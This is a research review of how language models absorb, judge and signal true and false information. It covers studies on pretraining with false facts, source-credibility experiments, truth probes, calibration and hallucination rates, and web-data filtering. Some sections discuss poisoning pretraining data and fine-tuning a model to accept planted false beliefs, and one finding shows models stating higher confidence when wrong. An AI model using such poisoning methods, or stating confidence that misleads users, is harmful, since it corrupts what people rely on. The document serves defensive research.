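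In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on competing true and false versions of 52 well-known facts, such as whether the fastest animal is the cheetah or the tiger. The versions appeared as social media posts, news, forum threads, encyclopaedia entries and academic prose. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Typically, another quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version.

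True statements therefore protect a model much better than warnings do. This fits the account of a training step, because the true documents raise the probability of the true words. So protection also depends on how often each version appears, as in Krestnikov's experiments with a single false rule. The training text in this study contained only these facts, so it was far narrower than real pretraining, where a model would also see indirect evidence about cheetahs.

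Competition from true documents cannot help when nobody has written any, as with a newly invented disease such as bixonimania, which no older articles on the web identify as fictional. But models usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to learn one of Slocum's false facts. Bixonimania had only five, which is another reason to think that the first chatbots to repeat the name had found it through a web search.

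*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that small amounts of planted data can change large models, so the numbers above are not a safe minimum. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch and found that a tiny share of slanted text shifted the models' preferences between rival companies. Later fine-tuning on ordinary conversations removed most of the effect in the larger models. The researchers measured preferences, not factual beliefs, but the result suggests that experiments that stop after one stage of training may overstate what survives in a finished system.

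### Training a different stance

Training also affects whether a model treats a statement as a claim or a fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a special tag in Qwen3-8B's prompt. When the original model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, so it was still treating the statement as something it had been told. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about many false facts, placing each fact in the tag before its document, and tested the model on facts it had never seen.

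A belief counted only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt or the tag. The belief rate on simple questions rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model's activations showed signs that it registered the tagged facts as false, but the trained model's activations showed almost none. The planted beliefs were weaker than those from training on each fact separately, and the model gave them up more often when a user pushed back. Still, the model learned to stop keeping track of where statements came from, and this carried over to new statements.

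Penman instead trained models to treat false documents as fictional. In one method, called in-context distillation, a copy of the model is told that the documents are fictional and then answers questions about them. The model being trained learns to give the same answers while it learns the documents. In the two longest experiments, one of which used the Sheeran story, the trained model identified the content as fictional in 95% and 100% of its answers. The training data included the judgment that the documents were fictional, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves out. However, this method needs new questions and answers for every subject.

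To avoid that, Penman built a set of small networks that adjust the gradient at each training step. He trained them on about 4,000 invented subjects, so that learning from a document would have roughly the same effect as learning from the informed copy's answers. He then froze the networks and used them while fine-tuning models on new documents that carried no warnings. Across the four sets of documents, the models described the content as fictional in 76% to 94% of answers. They learned both what the documents claimed and that the claims were fiction, which is close to the claim records that Scientist AI would store. They scored at least as well as the original model on general tests.

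Building the gradient editor took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and Penman has tested it on only one 8-billion-parameter model. The result is still strong evidence that models do not need general intelligence to learn a document's contents without believing them. But the editor applies the same stance to every document without judging whether it is true, so a model trained with it on an accurate textbook would presumably learn that the textbook was fiction.

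## Experiments on how models judge sources they are given

Models follow warnings about false documents much better when the documents are in their context than when they are trained on them, but most documents come without a warning. A model with web search or a folder of files therefore has to work out which documents to rely on. Researchers have studied this by asking models to rate news sites, answer questions from contradictory documents and settle disagreements between colleagues.

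### Rating news sites

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they could rate most news outlets. The larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, to label 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate sites on matters such as accuracy, corrections and ownership. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They were worse at recognising reliable sites, with Llama 4 Maverick labelling 35% of them unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%. The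 models also tended to label reliable right-leaning sites unreliable more often than other reliable sites, perhaps because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training data.

The models did nearly as well with only a site's address as with its homepage. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models rely on associations from training instead of evaluating the content. People who recognise a newspaper's name do much the same, and reputation can be better evidence than one day's headlines. But if models rely on such associations, tests with well-known outlets can't show how they would judge unfamiliar ones.

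Of the studies discussed here, only this one also gave the task to people. Fifty Italian-speaking adults without special expertise followed the same steps as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On 27 Italian-language sites, the agents identified every unreliable one but struggled with the reliable ones, while the participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's ratings. However, a rater that rejected everything would also identify every unreliable site, and the agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable, so the agents' advantage may be smaller than it looks.

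Human participants and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually ranked transparency about ownership among the top three criteria, as professional fact-checkers might, while the human participants often ranked it last and gave more weight to tone and writing style.

### Knowing which source is better and using it

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the facts and the sources so that models could not rely on memories of real outlets. A model read two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model chose between the two values. The researchers then attributed each table to a source, such as a fictional town's newspaper or a social media user, and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer.

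Of 13 openly available models, 11 preferred information from government bodies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. But this preference could reverse when less credible sources repeated their version, even though repetition adds no evidence if the sources copied each other. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, models usually expressed the same preference more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they named the source they had not favoured when answering.

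Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, a test of media literacy, found a larger gap of this kind. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of encyclopaedias, newspapers, web forums, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy theories. Each document carried a matching web address or other source label, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant web pages. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and set three tasks. The error rates below are for the least trustworthy source, the conspiracy text:

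| Task | Correct response | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that only the conspiracy text covers | Decline to answer | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 46.7% |
| Answer when an encyclopaedia contradicts the text | Give the encyclopaedia's figure | 11.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Write a summary from both | Leave out the text's claims | 20.5% | 26.8% | 42.2% | 8.0% |

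All of these except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They almost always chose the better of two contradictory sources, so they could tell the sources apart. But when only the bad source had an answer, most models used it anyway. In one summary task, Gemini noted that fan fiction was not a factual source, then named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. The larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models did little or no better than the smaller ones.

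Some of the errors are debatable. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired Reuters articles with others on the same topic from unreliable sites and inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini declined to choose in 22% of cases, often while explaining that Reuters was more trustworthy. This counted as an error, but a cautious reader might also hesitate to settle such a detail from one report.

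Asking a model to judge its sources explicitly may not help much either. In a small experiment for *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Impossible statistics in a work chat

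Checking a source's claim can take calculation, unlike reading its web address. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how models judge such claims, running more than a million trials with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. In each trial, the model read a chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own estimate. The chats were about customer retention at a company seeking investment, the return on an advertising campaign, and the prevalence of a disease.

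In one version of the investment chat, a senior partner puts retention at 85%, a bank at 82% and a customer company at 80%, while an analyst's model gives 49%. The analyst's message could make a bare claim, describe a plausible method, or describe an unsuitable method in technical jargon. The plausible method could come with valid statistics, impossible ones or none, and the unsuitable method could come with or without statistics.

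The valid version reported 2,400 accounts and a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%. The impossible version described the same data and method but reported an interval of 48.97% to 49.03% and a tiny *p*-value. By the standard formula, an interval that narrow would require more than 10 million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

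The focal value is the analyst's number, and the consensus is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In the example, the consensus is (85 + 82 + 80)/3 = 82.3. Sonnet 4.5, in a trial like this one, described the interval as "unrealistically precise" but still decided to give the analyst significant weight and estimate about 52% to 55%. An estimate of 54% gives

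SPI = (54 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.85.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a plausible method and valid statistics to the bare claim raised the SPI by 0.445 on average. This is reasonable, since the other sources explained much less about where their numbers came from. But the models gave too much weight to impossible statistics. Adding these to the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Unsuitable jargon had almost no effect on the estimates. Mentioning conflicts of interest changed the SPI by only 0.018, and the partner's seniority made no difference. However, the conflicts were easy to miss. For example, the analyst mentioned in passing having brought in the deal.

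The chats had no true retention rate, so the SPI measures influence, not accuracy. An analyst might also have a sound estimate but misreport its interval. But an impossible interval is no reason to trust the estimate more than if the analyst had reported no statistics.

### Whether the models could find the flaw

The researchers also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted how often a review named the actual flaw:

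| Subject | Flaw | Reviews that named it, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | Confidence interval far too narrow | 95–100% |
| Disease prevalence | Correlation of 0.97, when noise in the data limits it to about 0.75 | 20–97% |
| Advertising | *p*-value of 0.00003, below the minimum for the experiment | 0–23% |

Spotting the advertising flaw requires specialist knowledge. The campaign ran in seven of 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to choose those seven. A test that compares the actual choice with all the alternatives therefore can't give a *p*-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The low figure for disease prevalence comes from GPT-5.4, while the other five models named that flaw at least 75% of the time.

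In the chats, the models raised these doubts much less often. The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of the investment chats, and the other two flaws in about 6% or fewer. When they questioned the interval, they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

The 74% average hides an important difference between the subjects. No model could reliably name the advertising flaw, so the advertising results mostly reflect missing knowledge. The retention chats are a better test of whether models use what they know, and there three of the models did discount the impossible interval. Pradhan and Goley calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate, averaged over chats with different patterns of agreement:

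| Model, retention chats | Analyst's share: method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no extra credit for the impossible interval, while the other three models gave more than half the extra credit they gave for a valid one. Opus even counted the impossible interval against the analyst when asked only to name the most credible source. It chose the analyst in 94% of retention chats when the message described only the method, but in 52% when the message included the impossible interval. Some models therefore take into account the flaw they can detect, though less than their reviews would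 suggest.

Pradhan and Goley think training is the cause. Published statistics are almost always consistent with each other, so a model can learn to recognise the style of careful analysis without learning to check the numbers. Over four stages of OLMo's training after pretraining, the difference in SPI between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

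Turning reasoning on or off did not improve how the four models that allowed it handled impossible statistics. Reasoning models do have an advantage on the SMeL Test, perhaps because a model there only has to notice that an address belongs to a fan fiction site, while in the chat it has to start a calculation without being asked.

### Asking models to check

The researchers then tried three additional instructions in chats where the analyst stood alone. Telling the models to think critically about all sources had no meaningful effect. Telling them to verify that the statistics were consistent made most of them rely less on the analyst whether the statistics were impossible or valid. The third instruction was a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. It changed the SPI as follows:

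| Model | Usual instructions: impossible / valid | With checklist: impossible / valid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.48 |

With the prompts, Opus and Sonnet became much less willing to rely on valid evidence. But the checklist also widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in every model, for Opus from 0.01 to 0.22. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the prompts produce general scepticism instead of discernment is therefore too strong. In practice, a developer could write such a checklist only after working out which flaws to expect.

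### Citations attached to true and false claims

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested how models respond to citations. They attached real or invented citations, each with an author, a publication and a year, to about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Another language model checked the replies for errors, and its verdicts largely agreed with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,500.

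Invented citations raised all seven models' error rates on true claims. The increase was 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 10 for Gemma 4 31B, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for the older Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors in Claude, GPT and Llama, by 7 points for Claude and 14 for Llama, but increased them slightly in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini.

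Khurana and colleagues describe the problem as deference to authority. That fits the Gemma and Phi results on false claims, but deference should also have made models more willing to accept true claims that came with a citation. Claude, GPT and Llama seem to have become more doubtful of every claim with a citation, which made them more accurate on false claims and less accurate on true ones. Some doubt was justified, because about half the citations came from a different field than the claim, and even the real citations attached to general-knowledge claims were irrelevant to them. But the models should not have let a poor citation count against a fact they could otherwise recognise.

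The prestige of the publication named in an invented citation made no consistent difference, and an obscure journal had about the same effect as a leading one. This agrees with the result for the partner's seniority in the work chats, but Schuster and colleagues found clear preferences among sources. In their experiment the two versions were equally plausible, so the model had little besides the source to judge by. Their sources, such as a government registry and an anonymous user, also differed more than two journals do.

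### People, tools and newer models

In most of these experiments, models responded to visible details such as a web address, a precise number or a repeated claim, and did less to check whether these meant anything. People often do the same. Pradhan and Goley cite earlier studies in which meaningless equations and irrelevant neuroscience terms impressed human readers, whereas most of the models they tested gave little weight to unsuitable jargon. But nobody gave people the same work chats, SMeL documents or citation prompts, so we don't know whether a busy office worker would notice the impossible interval.

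The scenarios are also weak evidence about systems that can search and calculate. Pradhan and Goley's models had no tools, and a web search for the fictional agencies in the SMeL Test would have found nothing. A short program could calculate the right confidence interval, but Opus did that without one when it reviewed the analyst's message. Tools would help with such errors only if something prompted the system to use them. A developer could do this by having a model review each source separately before combining them, but would still need a way to separate serious flaws from minor ones, because the models also criticised valid messages.

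Access to web pages is not enough for models to judge sources well either. The Gemini agents that Loru and colleagues built could fetch articles, but they agreed with NewsGuard less often than models that saw only a homepage. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different sites and languages.

The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, and companies have since released more capable ones. A fairer test of current systems would give them a question with a known answer and real sources they could look up, without telling them to check anything.

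## Measurements of truth signals and uncertainty inside models

Several models relied on an analyst's statistics even though they could name the flaw in them, so a model's answers don't always show what it has worked out. For this reason, researchers have looked for signs of truth and uncertainty in activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text.

### Building a truth probe

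Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they have labelled, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" (true) and "The city of Riga is in Estonia" (false), and save the activations from one layer, usually at the last token. The simplest method subtracts the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones, which gives a direction that points from false statements toward true ones.

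Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 2), the direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the probe labels anything above 2.5 as true. A new statement at (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe labels it true. The researchers then test the probe on another subject, such as medicines, because a probe fitted to statements about cities may have learned a pattern that is specific to cities.

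In 2022 Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, a direction inside models that separates true statements from false ones. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction that gave the two probabilities adding up to 1. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits them with showing that models can represent whether a statement is true even when they give the wrong answer. Their constraint can't show which end of the direction is "true", since replacing every probability *p* with 1 − *p* satisfies it equally well. Reports from sources of unknown reliability have the same ambiguity. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found that a straight-line separation between true and false statements appeared in several model families and carried over from one subject to another.

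Later tests found limits. Many of them use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that, from the fourth layer onwards, were nearly perfect on simple statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0. A likely reason is that early layers encode the association between "Riga" and "Latvia", which is also present in "Riga is not in Latvia". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence, so those layers seem to represent what a sentence asserts.

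Researchers disagree about how widely a single probe works. *Correctness Is a Direction* cites a 2025 finding that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but fail on very different ones, which suggests that models have several notions of truthfulness. But *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one of four datasets also worked well on the other three, using activations from the same layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Those datasets may have had more in common than the tasks in the 2025 finding. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that simple probes can find a truth direction when a model represents one distinctly, so when a probe fails, the cause may be the model rather than the method.

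### Statements the model knows nothing about

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) identifies three mistaken assumptions behind most probes. The first is that a probe can classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has learned nothing about the subject. The second is that the researchers' labels match the model's knowledge. A map shows that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model with no training data about Bissau has no basis for either answer. The third is that the truth signal is at the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is no claim to judge until the word "Latvia".

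Researchers wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, plus a third group about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their method trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and learns which tokens carry the signal. They tested it on 16 openly available models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Older two-label probes often confidently classified the statements about invented cities as true or false, even when they could abstain. The new probes did better, including on subjects absent from their training. Asking the models directly was also unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer.

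The true and false directions did not point exactly opposite ways, so the model does not represent falsehood as just the opposite of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also pushed the activations along each probe's true direction. This changed the probability of the correct next words more than that of random words, with a standardised effect of 0.44 for the new probe and 0.16 for the simple difference of averages, so the model appears to use the signal. One older probe had nearly as large an effect, 0.41, but classified statements less reliably, so influence on the output doesn't guarantee reliable classification.

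A system would need the third category when it first reads about bixonimania. However, "Staakess" and "Marbate" are odd strings of letters, so the probe may partly be detecting unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing with real events that happened after a model's training data ends. A claim that joined familiar names in a new way would be an even harder test.

### Truth or what the text treats as true

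A probe fitted to statements labeled true or false may detect whether a claim is common in text rather than whether it is true. For example, Riga is in Latvia, and most web pages that give its location are correct. Both kinds of probe would score equally well on such statements.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a model would develop such a signal. The researchers trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a longer period it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss. If a text has just given the wrong location for Riga, it is more likely to give the wrong location for the next city, so detecting the first mistake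 helps the model predict the second. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

This supports the idea that predicting text can reward a model for tracking truth. But the network can detect a mistake only by comparing it with what it has memorised. If most pages had placed Riga in Estonia, the network would presumably have memorised that and treated the correct pages as wrong.

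The false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted in models support the same conclusion. Even a strict probe did not distinguish the most plausible ones from real knowledge, although planting them had changed only the text and not the world. Less plausible ones were still distinguishable, so the signal also seems to depend on how well a claim fits everything else the model has learned.

Truth signals inside models may depend on superficial features of the wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes reached AUCs between 0.75 and 0.98 on several datasets in their original wording. The AUC fell in every model as superficial changes made the statements less like familiar text, even for questions the model answered correctly. Larger models were no more robust and may have been less so. Rewording affected the probes less than it affected the model's answers when asked whether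 a statement was true.

These results suggest that the signals inside models track what the training text treats as true more closely than what is true. The two agree for most of geography and medicine, so a developer could use a probe to flag a page that puts Riga in Estonia. A probe would be much less useful for flagging a myth that most pages repeat.

### Calibration and the reward for guessing

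A system can also judge its own answers, and calibration measures how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it then gives another 50 answers with 60% confidence and 30 are right, those answers have no gap, and its average gap over all 150 answers is (100 × 20 + 50 × 0)/150, or about 13 points. Calibration doesn't require knowledge, because somebody who gave every statement in a true-or-false quiz a 50% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated if half the statements were true.

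Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models that still state falsehoods. If a model gave its likelier outputs too much probability overall, scaling them down would lower the loss, so training tends to correct the error. But some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would let anyone work them out from similar facts, so a model that has to produce a date will usually get it wrong. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

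They prove a lower limit on such errors using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The proof assumes that every training sentence is true, so a model trained on data with no falsehoods would still make things up unless later training taught it to decline to answer.

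Later training often does the reverse, they argue, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects

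*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points if it answers. This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.75. At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*, so a penalty of 9 sets the bar at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the standard tests to state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust to it.

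Test scores influence a model only indirectly, but training with right-or-wrong rewards has a similar effect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such rewards often make reasoning models less calibrated. In the paper's alternative, the model states its confidence with each answer, and a Brier score is subtracted from its reward. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81, and one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. The model does best on this score by stating its real chance of being right. Training this way improved both accuracy and calibration.

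Kalai and colleagues also note that a simple program could avoid made-up answers entirely by looking up a fixed set of questions in a table, using a calculator for sums, and answering "I don't know" to everything else. This narrow system would identify questions it could not answer, but it could not assess a claim outside its table.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by a company that evaluates AI models, asks factual questions about business, law, health, science and other subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed, meaning that it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. A model that got 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and declined 30 would have a rate of 10/40, or 25%. The company's figures for four leading models differ widely:

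| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

These differences don't follow general ability. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Carbon 59 points on the company's overall index and Opus 58. Nor do they follow knowledge. The test's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got 65% right and 17% wrong. Which model looks better depends on the price of a mistake:

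| Scoring | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a wrong answer | 59 | 65 |
| A wrong answer costs 1 | 54 | 48 |
| A wrong answer costs 3 | 45 | 13 |

Opus might guess less if its instructions stated the penalty, so the last row describes its current behavior, not the limit of what it could do.

The differences probably come mainly from how developers train models to respond when they are unsure. A one-billion-parameter model ranked first in an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis rankings, with a hallucination rate of 1%. A model that small knows relatively little, so it must have declined to answer almost everything it didn't know. Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy in the first version of the test, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, Google's models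 had some of the lowest rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, too small a gain in knowledge to explain the drop in guessing.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, found similar differences with 3,000 questions chosen to lie at or beyond the edge of a model's knowledge. The questions concerned invented people and places, events after the end of training, obscure facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. All 14 models were nearly perfect at finding an answer that was actually in a document, so reading ability does not explain the differences. The models had no web search and answered without extended reasoning. Five of them illustrate the range:

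| Model | Declined or hedged | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 52 points |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 14 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 74 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 70 points |

Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer more often than the much newer Claude 5 Sonnet, but when it did answer, its confidence was a far worse guide to whether it was right. GPT-5.4-mini rarely declined, yet had the second-smallest calibration gap of the 14 models. Declining and being calibrated are therefore partly separate skills. The gaps are large because half the questions had no answer the model could get right, so any confidence in a direct answer to those questions counted against it. A model that refused every question would also do very well on restraint here, but its net score on AA-Omniscience would be zero.

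### What a model's text can reveal

A user usually sees only the text of an answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four openly available families how confident they were in their answers. The models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong, with AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. They were most confident about things that sounded plausible but were made up, such as a syndrome with an invented name.

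Mason and Anand argue that no amount of training could fully solve this through text alone. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. A model given only the question responds the same way in both cases. To be honest in both, it would have to answer correctly more than half the time and decline more than half the time, which is impossible. Access to documents helps only if somebody can check the result. When checking is impractical, a true answer and an invented one earn the same reward, much as in the impossibility theorem on honest reports.

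The first proof shows less than it seems to, because its definition of honesty allows only a definite answer or a refusal. A model could instead write that it has no record of the study and thinks there is a 10% chance the study exists. The proof would also apply to a person who had never heard of Dr. Yamamoto. Text can still be informative given these measurements, since a signal that is reliably backwards can be reversed, which turns an AUC of 0.28 into 0.72. Claude 5 Sonnet's relatively small gap also suggests that stated confidence can be informative in some models.

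Mason and Anand propose giving users the probabilities behind each token along with the text. A program can use these to calculate entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability. High entropy suggests doubt. For a choice between two tokens, entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5 and 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Entropy predicted whether answers were right with an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length. It improved on the text-based methods by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points when there was time to check 10% to 30% of answers. It also failed on citations, because entropy was lower for invented citations than for real ones.

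False information in the context can mislead such measures too. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked the model Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was. It replied "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training data ended. When given a text saying that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump, and its internal scores for that answer were higher. They then rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors and tested three models. Many answers changed from right to wrong while the measured uncertainty stayed low. Low entropy may therefore indicate only that the supplied text clearly supports an answer, even if the text is false.

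Zhou and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used token probabilities to find the parts of an answer where the model was least certain, then trained a probe on the activations at those points to predict whether the answer was right. This worked better than the uncertainty measures alone. But the probe learned from answers that another model had marked against a known solution, so it too needs someone to have established the truth for its training examples.

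## How developers use models to select and rewrite training data

Pretraining applies the same rule to every sentence, so developers who want a model to learn from better text have to choose that text beforehand. Trillions of tokens are too many for people to read, so developers now leave much of the choice to other models. These models mostly judge pages on how educational or well written they are, not on whether they are true.

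### From Common Crawl to FineWeb-Edu

Many companies keep their selection methods secret. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets, published its own. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe two collections of English web pages, FineWeb and its educational subset FineWeb-Edu. They built them as follows:

1. They extracted the text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and used simple rules to drop adult sites, other languages and repetitive text. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
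2. They removed near-copies within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. Further rules, such as one against pages where few lines end in punctuation, cut this to the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.
3. The language model Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
4. The team trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the rest.
5. The classifier scored all of FineWeb, and the team dropped every page below 3. The remaining 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb, became FineWeb-Edu.

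The classifier needed 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips to score every page, and the large model would have needed far more. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many tokens remain. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset built from FineWeb, gives 5.4 trillion tokens for a threshold of 2.

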